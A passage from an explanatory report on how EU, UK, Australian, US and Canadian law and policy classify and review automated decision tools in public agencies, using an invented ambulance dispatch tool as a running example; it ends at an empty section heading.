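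The SCHUFA ruling weakens the position of an agency that relies on a nominal reviewer. The court considered what usually happened after a low score, not how carefully anyone at the bank had looked at the application. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the score therefore counted as a decision because of a factual finding. Suppose dispatchers in the invented ambulance service keep the tool's proposed category on 98% of calls. A caller's lawyer could argue that the tool had made the decision before the dispatcher clicked. The service would reply that the tool is usually right and that its dispatchers do check, but it would need its catch rate, the share of the tool's errors that dispatchers catch, to support that reply.

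An ambulance service that runs its own tool could also argue that its situation differs from SCHUFA, which involved an applicant, a bank and a separate credit agency. The court's concern about circumvention depended on that split, and the service can't claim that somebody else made the decision. The court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", so it is uncertain how far the ruling reaches inside a single agency.

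If the service let the tool act alone, Article 22 would almost certainly apply, since a place in an ambulance queue can affect a person more than a loan decision. The exceptions for consent and contract fit emergencies badly, because an unconscious patient can't consent and a call for an ambulance is not normally a contract. Article 22 has no exception for protecting someone's life, although the GDPR elsewhere lets organisations process personal data for that purpose. The remaining exception is for decisions authorised by law. For health data, Article 22 also requires explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble adds that such a decision should not concern a child, which would be hard to ensure in an ambulance queue.

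An EU ambulance service would therefore probably need legislation before it could let a tool rank calls alone. A general permission like Sweden's may not be enough by itself, because the CJEU says the authorising law must contain safeguards, including measures to minimise errors and a right to human intervention. Section 28 contains none, so a Swedish agency would have to find them elsewhere in Swedish law.

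### The UK's 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026 and allow most significant automated decisions, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it is taken without "meaningful human involvement". This covers reviewers who click without considering the case more directly than the EU text does, because it is hard to describe them as meaningfully involved. The Act does not set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

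The relaxation may make it easier for a British council to automate a decision about a parking permit, but it changes little for an ambulance service ranking emergency calls. For decisions that use health data, the Act keeps a restriction close to the old one. The service needs either the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest.

### Pintarich and the missing decision

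In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered what had gone on in an official's mind. In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72 in tax and interest, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest.

The request went to the officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano. He had legal authority to grant it in full, but wrongly believed that a more senior officer had to approve anything above A$75,000. After speaking to Pintarich and the accountant, he keyed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. The letter, issued in the Deputy Commissioner's name, said the Deputy Commissioner agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest.

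Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. He argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest and could not use it again.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one. The majority agreed that his reading of the letter was the natural one. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter alone was not a decision. They accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

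Justice Kerr, dissenting, doubted that they would be. He thought the expectation of a human mental process was "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Kerr reasoned that the office would have been bound if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a faulty draft without checking it, and that using a template made no difference. This seems the better rule for anyone who deals with a government, because they can't know what the officer who sent a letter was thinking. Kerr's view did not prevail, and the Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused permission to appeal that October.

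An Australian agency with a nominal reviewer may therefore not have made the decisions it thinks it made. If an officer approves a hundred machine-drafted outcomes without considering any of them, people who received favourable outcomes may be unable to rely on them, and people who received unfavourable ones may argue that the agency never used its power. The comparison with Pintarich is not exact, because Celantano never meant to cancel the interest, whereas an officer who clicks "approve" does mean to approve something. A court might accept that as enough of a mental process. The majority also said that their test might not suit every issue.

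### Australia after Robodebt

Parliament can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision. Kerr gave the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Australia has added such provisions one statute at a time, with no general rule about which decisions are suitable for automation.

The royal commission on Robodebt called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and its summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), said the framework was still under consideration in August 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government chose the Attorney-General to lead its development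 in July 2026. Independent MP Kate Chaney then introduced her own *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) on 7 September. The parliamentary tracker OPAX, in *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no stage after that day.

Meanwhile, parliament extended automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. In July, iTnews reported that the bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", a term that covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The bill expressly included discretion, which Germany's section 35a excludes from automation. By including states of mind, it also addressed the gap that decided Pintarich's case.

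Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, called it "baffling" that the NDIS bill would allow automated decisions in such a sensitive area with so few safeguards. They wanted the bill to specify which kinds of decision are safe to automate. The last Senate amendments, set out in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), covered fraud, debt recovery and other matters, but not automated decisions. Weisenberger (2026), in a hostile account titled *Robodebt encore?*, says that the bill became law on 20 August and that the final version gives decision-making powers to a computer program.

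At the end of 2026, Australia has a new statute that extends automation, but a general framework exists only as a government plan and a private member's bill.

### Automation bias as a legal fault

Automation bias can make a decision unlawful even where the agency has kept a person in charge. Zerilli and colleagues describe two ways this could happen in the UK. An official who treats the tool's output as binding "fetters" their discretion, in practice refusing to make the choice the law gave them. Courts already object when officials blindly follow a departmental policy, and blindly following software is very similar. If an outside supplier wrote the software, the official may also have improperly delegated their power to that supplier.

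Procedural fairness is at risk too. A person facing a serious decision should normally be able to put their case to someone who will consider it and could be persuaded. If the official always accepts the score, nothing the person says can change the result.

An agency can create the same defect by design. In November 2025 Australia made it mandatory to use a tool that sets funding levels for older people's care from data that human assessors collect. iTnews reported that many people whose health had worsened received a lower level of support after asking for a reassessment, and that the assessors could not override the tool. The department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to require that such tools support professional judgement and do not replace it, but the lower house had not passed it as of July.

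Restoring the override would give assessors the power to disagree but would not ensure that they used it. To prove automation bias, a lawyer would have to show how the officials worked, and most officials will say that they considered the case. Logs could help disprove this. If the hypothetical dispatchers approve categories in one second when the transcript takes twenty seconds to read, the timestamps are strong evidence that they approved them without reading it.

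Whether an agency breaks the law by relying uncritically on an automated tool is still mostly untested in court. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and health care in six countries and found none where fairness problems from automation bias had been a major concern. They thought uncritical reliance on a tool "probably" breaches UK law, and expected more litigation about public-sector algorithms in general.

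Their practical advice is in tension with this legal analysis. Where software clearly outperforms people at part of a task, they would bar staff from interfering with its output, since human corrections could make the results worse. They would leave matters of judgement to people, so the advice suits tasks such as calculating a dosage or estimating a distance. But unless a statute allowed it, an agency that applied the advice to a discretionary decision would be deliberately fettering its discretion, however accurate the software was.

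### Machines that decide about nobody in particular

All these rules developed around decisions about individuals, such as a tax bill, a loan or a care package. Much of the automation in safety-critical agencies makes no decisions of this kind. A railway signalling system sets a route for a train, and a reactor protection system shuts down a plant. Neither evaluates personal data or issues a decision that someone could appeal.

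Suppose the invented ambulance service buys a second tool, which moves idle ambulances between standby points based on where the next calls are predicted. One evening it sends two crews from the north of the city to the south, and the average wait in the north rises from eight minutes to eleven. Someone there may die as a result. But that person had not yet called when the tool moved the crews, so the move was not a decision about them in the sense of Article 22.

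| Legal rule | When it applies | Tool that ranks callers alone | Tool that moves idle ambulances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule against passing on powers | The law gives the choice to a particular official | Only if the law names who must rank calls | Only if the law names who must place crews |
| Germany, section 35a | A fully automated, binding decision in an individual case | Probably not, because ranking is a practical step | Probably not |
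| EU, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a significant effect on a person | Almost certainly | Probably not |
| UK, 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Almost certainly, with the stricter rule for health data | Probably not |
| Safety law | Varies by sector, usually where a failure could injure people | Depends on the sector's rules | Depends on the sector's rules |

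For most machines that control equipment, the main legal limits come from safety law, but other laws may also apply. German courts treat a traffic sign as an administrative act addressed to everyone who encounters it, so a lawyer could argue that section 35a covers an automatically changing speed limit. The EU AI Act also covers some systems because of their use, even if they do not make decisions about a particular person.

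Safety regulators such as EASA want evidence about how a system can fail and how much harm would follow. They care much less about whether a statute gave the choice to a human official. A reactor protection system can therefore lawfully act alone on a matter of life and death, while a German authority needs a specific legal provision before a computer may issue a parking permit. This difference makes some sense, because people may need to argue their personal circumstances when they apply for a permit, but not when a reactor has to shut down.

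Aviation and nuclear power have regulators that examine equipment before it is used. Depending on the country, software that repositions ambulances may have no such regulator, and data protection law may not restrict it either. The ambulance service's own formal decision could then be the only check before the software starts moving crews.

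## Which proposals must go to formal review

Agencies screen proposals first because they cannot send every piece of software to formal review. The invented ambulance service might run forty programs, from payroll to satellite navigation, and a board that examined them all with equal care would take years to reach the dispatch tool. The team that wants a tool describes what the tool produces and who acts on the output. An official then applies a test to that description, and the result determines whether the tool gets a full review, a lighter one or none.

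US agencies apply the same test but organise this step differently. The federal technology news site FedScoop reports in *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) that the Department of Energy wrote a checklist and the Department of Labor uses a form. The Department of Transportation has a committee on safety, rights and security that advises its chief AI officer.

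An AI use can miss formal review at any point. At Veterans Affairs (VA), staff found clinical uses for their chat tools that nobody had proposed, so those uses went unscreened. A team can also describe a tool too narrowly, an official can read the test for review too narrowly, or the agency can call the tool a pilot and leave it running.

### The "principal basis" test

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set the US test in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21 that took effect in April 2025. An AI use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Deciding how urgent an ambulance call is clearly has a significant effect on safety, so whether a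 dispatch tool is high-impact depends on how much that decision relies on the tool's output.

OMB wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. It gave no threshold. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so a tool isn't exempt just because a dispatcher clicks to approve its output. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without being high-impact itself, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. A tool might therefore fall outside the category if the person involved has their own reasons for the decision.

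OMB also listed 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact. The first includes the safety-critical functions of emergency services and traffic control systems. Others cover patient diagnosis and the movement of vehicles that could seriously injure people. An official who concludes that a listed use does not meet the definition must send the chief AI officer a written determination. The chief AI officer can overturn it at any time.

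The presumption is weaker than it looks because OMB limited the list to AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, so a tool must meet the contested half of the definition before the presumption applies. The Biden administration's memorandum also used "principal basis" in its definitions, but its lists of presumed uses covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. An official would have found it hard to argue that a dispatch tool did not significantly influence dispatchers. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still uses the older wording to help determine which research projects agencies must list.

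Once a use has the label, the agency must apply minimum practices to it, such as the testing and extra oversight required for VA's AI scribe. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the tool, unless the chief AI officer granted a waiver.

### The exemption for pilots

Under M-25-21, a pilot is exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is of limited scale and duration.
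- The chief AI officer certifies it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

Some exemption is necessary, because an agency often needs a trial to collect the evidence a full review would require. But OMB set no maximum number of people or months. At 1,000 calls a day, a three-month pilot covering every call in the invented service would affect about 90,000 callers. No call taker could ask someone reporting a cardiac arrest to opt in, so the words "when possible" would remove the opt-in condition. The service could keep the risk low by running the tool without showing dispatchers its output, then comparing its categories with theirs.

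Agencies have also labelled tools already in use as "pilots". The January 2026 inventory of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave pilot status to a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the tool had been operational since September 2024. In July, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although it had gone into operation the previous September. ICE gave no reason and deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".

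That change may have been genuine, since an agency can sensibly scale a tool back while it finishes the safeguards. If so, the inventory should show how many officers lost access and when the pilot ends. Without those details, people outside the agency can't tell whether it reduced the deployment or only relabeled it.

### What agencies reported

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. VA had 215 of the 445. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

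The share of uses classed as high-impact varies widely among agencies. NASA classed one of its 425 uses as high-impact and explained that strict safety standards for human spaceflight had kept most of its systems in research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration identified none. A low number can be justified, but in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

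It is harder to explain why the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* In 2024, HHS reported a tool to work through a backlog of "notices of concern" about the safety of children released from its care. The tool would extract information from the notices and recommend which ones staff should look at first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry without the recommendations, which HHS judged not to be high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that forms are complete.

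This decision is reasonable if the tool has stopped ranking the notices. If it still ranks them, the department has left out the one function that could delay help for a child. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its published reasons are about two sentences long.

Most high-risk AI uses kept their label after the change of administration. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Another eight uses gained one. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. One of the 32 is used to triage threats at FBI field offices, a task quite close to ranking emergency calls.

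Agencies removed more high-impact labels around the April deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had removed the label from a records management system, and that the Department of Energy had removed it from two Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory. VA moved four high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, and filled in the required information for 90 others.

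Some of these changes were probably corrections. A general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's safety, and labeling everything high-impact wastes reviewers' time. But an agency has the most to gain from removing a label just before the requirements that come with it must be met, so a removal in April needs a stronger written explanation than one in any other month.

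Labeling a use high-impact did not guarantee safeguards either. Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. The safeguards may still have existed, but a reader could not confirm that from the inventory.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory at Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, objected that most high-impact systems combine software with a human process, so it "can be really hard to tell" whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. Friedler thought the wording confused some officials and gave others a loophole, and that "Is it part of the decision-making process?" would be a much easier test to apply.

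### The dispute over Homeland Security

DHS used the exception more than most agencies. In January, its active AI uses included 51 that it called high-impact, 108 that it did not, and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but then judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS said the AI supported a decision but was not its principal basis.

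One of them is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps officers who arrest and deport people by extracting information from records such as warrants. DHS argued that its outputs "are limited to normalized address data". That describes the output accurately but gives little information about its effect. Officers presumably have other grounds for looking for a particular person, and the tool may play no part in those. But the address can determine which door they knock on, and a wrong one sends them to someone else's home. ELITE could therefore be a principal basis for deciding where officers go.

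The department's surveillance towers scan the border and alert agents when the software detects something that is probably a person. DHS says it classes them as not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it has learned to recognise. Froude (2026) replied in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

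Froude is right, and the point matters for any tool that filters. Agents can check an alert by looking at the picture, but nobody checks the stretches of desert where the software raised no alert, so human reviewers see false alarms but not missed detections. The invented dispatch tool has the same weakness, because a dispatcher who opens calls in the tool's order will see a wrongly promoted call soon but a wrongly demoted one late. OMB warned in M-25-21 that risk can arise when AI "silently declines to take an action".

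Other parts of Froude's case go too far. Froude wrote that DHS had declined to classify its AI tools for immigration enforcement as high-impact, but DHS did give that label to Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for agents. Froude also argued that nobody can judge an AI output without being influenced by it. Even if that is true, an output can influence a decision without being its principal basis. An officer who reads an AI summary and then the whole file may be slightly swayed by the summary and still have good independent reasons for the decision.

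When DHS updated its inventory in July, it gave reasons for only some of the changes. It downgraded a visa database, saying officers use it as an advanced search function, and raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity app for travellers without explanation and deleted the risk information it had provided. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it", Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop. Bowman proposed requiring, at minimum, a written justification for every downgrade, which would take little effort.

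### The personnel office's reading

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, explained in more detail how human review affects the label. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) covers job applications, and OPM stressed that it was giving its own view after consulting OMB. But its reasoning would apply equally well to a control room.

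According to OPM, an output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic of the decision and then adopts the result. The inquiry is "functional, not formal", so it depends on where the justification for the decision actually comes from. For a tool that screens résumés, the official has to consult the application itself and be able to reach the same result without the tool's summary. If officials in practice approve the output without doing this, the use is high-impact, whatever the written procedure requires.

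OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. Its chief information officer, Starr, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average. Starr pointed out that an employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while the benefits of faster hiring go to other people.

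Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries objected that AI could summarise and assess candidates, with a large effect on who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices.

OPM's reading is stricter than the reasons many agencies gave in their inventories, because it doesn't accept a human's final decision as sufficient on its own. It is also much harder to apply at the right time, because screening takes place before a tool goes into use, when nobody knows how carefully staff will check its output. Officials can only predict whether staff will review the output independently, and the prediction can turn out wrong after staff have had six months to get used to the tool, or after one round of staff cuts. The use could then become high-impact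 with no change to the software or the written procedure, so nobody would have a reason to screen it again.

Independent review is especially difficult in emergency work. OPM assumed that an official would have time to read a file, but a dispatcher in the invented service needs about twenty seconds to read a transcript while other callers wait. The service could make the review more independent by hiding the tool's proposed category until the dispatcher has chosen one, but it would then lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

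### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, uses a wider definition. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker when a federal department uses it to make an administrative decision about a client or a related assessment. The directive therefore applies even if an official makes the final decision.

Before a system goes into production, the department fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with about 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation. The questions cover the kind of decision, the data, the people affected, and how serious and reversible the effects could be. The score on the risk questions is a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the range corresponds to one of four impact levels.

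| Level | Risk score | Likely effects | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | Lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

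Other duties also increase with the level. From Level II, the department needs outside experts to review the system, and at the higher levels it must give fuller explanations to people whose applications fail. This design is better than a single threshold because moving a proposal across a boundary adds or removes only some duties.

A weakness in the scoring, however, means that good paperwork about consultation and data quality can remove the requirement for a human decision, even though a mistake would do as much harm as before. If a project earns at least 80% of the available marks for mitigation, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. A system that scores 55% can therefore drop from Level III to Level II, where it may make decisions without a human. The scoring also relies on departments to answer the questions about their own projects.

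The broad definition has not ended arguments about which systems it covers. Canada's immigration department uses software called Chinook to lay out visa applications in a spreadsheet, so officers can work through many at once. The department did not treat Chinook as an automated decision system, because the software contains no algorithm that recommends or decides. Immigration lawyers objected that the layout affects which parts of an application an officer reads, a dispute that Friedler's line would also have caused.

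### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its purpose. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), explains that the high-risk purposes listed in Annex III of the Act include using AI to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities in dispatching police, firefighters and medical aid. Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients.

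The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how to read the list. They state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", since it doesn't change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk label. This rules out the argument that DHS and HHS relied on most.

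There is an exemption for systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, has to show that it does at least one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
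- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. The compliance company Secure Privacy says that providers must document and register each exemption, and that doubtful cases count as high-risk under the draft guidance.

The boundary of "preparatory" matters most for emergency services. According to *Essential Services Spotlight*, an analysis by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, software that supplies weather-risk information for positioning emergency resources in advance may qualify, provided a human commander still decides on dispatching. The invented service's second tool, which moves idle ambulances itself, would be less likely to qualify. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into small modules that each look preparatory, since the Commission would assess the combined system.

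The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An ambulance service can't meet that duty by assigning oversight to a dispatcher who has only two seconds to spend on each call.

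None of these duties applies to emergency dispatch yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027. European services that buy a ranking tool before then can follow the duties voluntarily, and those that expect to keep it beyond 2027 would be wise to write them into the contract.

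The European approach also has a gap. The provider makes the initial classification, based on the product's intended purpose, and has a commercial reason to understate what the product does. For example, a company could sell a note-taking program that also displays an urgency score. A service that started ranking calls by that score would take on the provider's legal duties, but it would realize this only if it knew the rule.

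### The dispatch tool under three tests

The US and Canadian rules bind only federal bodies, so neither would apply to a city ambulance service. Suppose, though, that the invented service had to screen its tool under each set of rules, first at "recommends", where dispatchers type in a category after seeing the tool's proposal, and then at "acts alone", where the tool queues the call itself.

| Rules | At "recommends" | At "acts alone" |
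|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | High-impact if dispatchers mostly adopt the proposal, arguably not if they judge each call independently | High-impact |
| Canada's directive | Covered, if ranking a call counts as an administrative decision or a related assessment | Covered on the same condition, but not permitted at Level III or IV |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |

Under M-25-21, whether the tool counts as high-impact depends mostly on its level of automation. At "acts alone", the tool's output must be a principal basis for the category, because nobody else helps choose it. At "recommends", the director would have to predict how the dispatchers will behave. If trials showed them changing 30% of the proposed categories after reading the transcript, the director could make a reasonable argument against the high-impact label. At 2% the argument would be weak, although a low figure might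 also mean that the tool is very accurate. The director could avoid the problem by accepting the label, which doesn't prohibit anything.

In Canada, the first question is whether putting a caller in a queue counts as an "administrative decision", which the directive defines as a decision under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. If it does, the irreversible harm from a missed cardiac arrest would raise the score at both settings. The tool would probably reach Level III or IV and could not act alone, unless the deduction for mitigation lowered it to Level II.

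The EU result is the same at both settings because the tool's purpose is the same. Proposing a category already counts as classifying an emergency call, so the exemption for preparatory work doesn't apply. It might apply if the tool only produced a transcript for a call taker who was still on the line and could correct it. At the "acts alone" setting, the service would also be subject to the data protection rules on automated decisions about health.

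### What a broader test would cost

Friedler's question is better for deciding which proposals an agency has to review. An official can answer it from a description of the workflow before anyone uses the tool, whereas the principal-basis test depends on how staff will behave. Friedler's question also gives an agency less room to justify skipping a review, because the official only has to find out whether anyone making the decision will see or act on the tool's output, not judge how much the decision rests on it.

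Whether a tool is part of a decision is too broad a question to determine how thorough its review should be, because email search, spelling correction and the software that draws the dispatcher's map can all be part of one. If agencies had kept the 110 uses that they first presumed to be high-impact and then excluded, the high-impact total would have risen by about a quarter, from 445 to 555. At DHS, the number of active high-impact uses would have almost doubled, from 51 to 97. Friedler's test would increase the total further, because it would also include tools that no agency had presumed to be high-impact.

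Reviewing more proposals doesn't necessarily improve safety. Agencies struggled to complete the required information for the uses they had already labelled, and a board with eight times as many files may read each one less carefully. Starr's complaint about overcautious agencies has some merit here, since delaying a dispatch tool that would have recognised cardiac arrests sooner can lead to deaths.

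The EU's draft guidance takes a middle course, with a test of whether an output "materially influences" a decision. The European Commission's online guide gives the example of a scoring system for social housing or unemployment benefits, which is high-risk because it helps officials evaluate applicants and materially influences who receives support. The test would cover most tools that rank people but not the spelling checker. But "materially" is still a matter of degree, and agencies would soon argue about it much as they now argue about "principal".

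Canada's graduated duties are a more promising way to limit the time spent on reviews. An agency can ask the broad question first, then base the depth of the review on what would happen to someone if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. Suppose that 12 of the invented service's 40 programs help handle a call, and that a full review takes 30 working days and a short one takes two. Full reviews of all 12 would take 360 days, over a year and a half of one person's work. Short reviews of all 12, followed by full reviews of the three most dangerous, would take 114 days. That is nearly four times as long as reviewing the dispatch tool alone, but a reviewer might notice that the transcription software sometimes drops the "not" from "not breathing".

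## Choosing the level: evidence and calculation

Once the invented dispatch tool has gone to full review, the director of operations needs to work out which level of automation would serve callers best. That requires knowing how often the tool and the dispatchers make mistakes, separately and together. A supplier can measure the tool's error rate, but only the service can measure the dispatchers' error rate and the joint one.

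### The option without AI

The analysis should start with the problem, not the tool. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, advises public agencies to set a measurable goal and list several solutions, including some that involve no technology. Srinivasan and Laird found plenty of guidance on reducing the risks of AI but little on deciding whether to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly criticizes state leaders who go straight to how to use AI without first asking whether they should. Virginia already requires its agencies to consider several options and determine that AI is the best one.

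Srinivasan and Laird would judge an AI option on the evidence that it works for the particular use, the quality of the data, the agency's readiness to run it, and the results of a risk assessment. As a warning, they cite California's employment department, which bought an AI system during the pandemic to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of which were legitimate.

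In the invented service, dispatchers working alone put 4% of calls in the wrong urgency category. The director could buy the tool or rewrite the questions that call takers ask. If better questions cut the errors to 2.5%, the tool has to beat 2.5%. The service should try both options in the same months, on randomly chosen shifts. If it compared the tool with last year's figures, it would credit the tool with any improvement that came from better training or a quieter winter.

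### A procedure for selecting a level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who divided work into four stages, also proposed a procedure for choosing how far to automate each one:

1. Decide which stages to automate, and propose a level for each.
2. Examine what that level does to people's mental workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency and their skills.
3. Examine how reliable the automation is and what a wrong decision or action would cost.
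4. Change the level if necessary, and repeat.

In this procedure, the buyer considers the people who will use the tool first and leaves its accuracy until the third step, because an accurate tool can still make its users worse at the parts of the job they keep.

Suppose the director proposes "acts after approval" for ranking calls. The service builds a simulator from old calls and puts 20 dispatchers through several shifts. To measure workload, it times them and counts the calls left waiting. To measure awareness, it freezes the screen without warning and asks which waiting caller is the sickest. It tests complacency by planting known errors among the tool's categories and counting how many the dispatchers correct. Skill takes longer to test, because the service has to switch the tool off after several months and compare the dispatchers' rankings with their rankings from before it arrived.

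If the dispatchers miss most of the planted errors, the director can drop the tool, or can lower the level to "recommends" or redesign the screen and then test again. Testing again matters because the steps affect one another. A more reliable tool gives dispatchers fewer reasons to look closely, so an update that improves accuracy can make earlier complacency results out of date.

The procedure doesn't set pass marks or specify how much awareness to give up for a shorter queue. The director should set those limits before the trial, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever the trial produced.

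### Performance when the automation fails

The 2014 meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning later questioned quantified the trade-off between performance when automation works and performance when it fails. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the conditions from least to most automated, ranked people's results in the same way, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They then averaged the correlations.

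| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

With more automation, people performed better while it worked but worse when it stopped working. Their workload also seemed to fall somewhat, but this result is weak, and two of the 12 experiments found a strong effect in the opposite direction.

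Both effects were larger in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, although not all six tested a breakdown. On the working levels, this boundary lies between "informs" and "recommends", and crossing it seldom raises a legal problem. The analysts' explanation was that people who choose actions themselves keep a better picture of the situation, which they need when they have to take over. They also found no degree of automation below which routine work improved without performance after a breakdown getting worse, so their results don't support the common advice to pick a middle level.

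Correlations between rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a director can't work out from a figure of −0.34 how many more callers the dispatchers would misrank during an outage. Jamieson and Skraaning also regard complex working systems as essentially unpredictable, so they would rather build up knowledge from those systems than deduce performance from experiments like these. For the invented service, the practical lesson is to include an unannounced breakdown in the simulator trial.

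### People and AI on the same task

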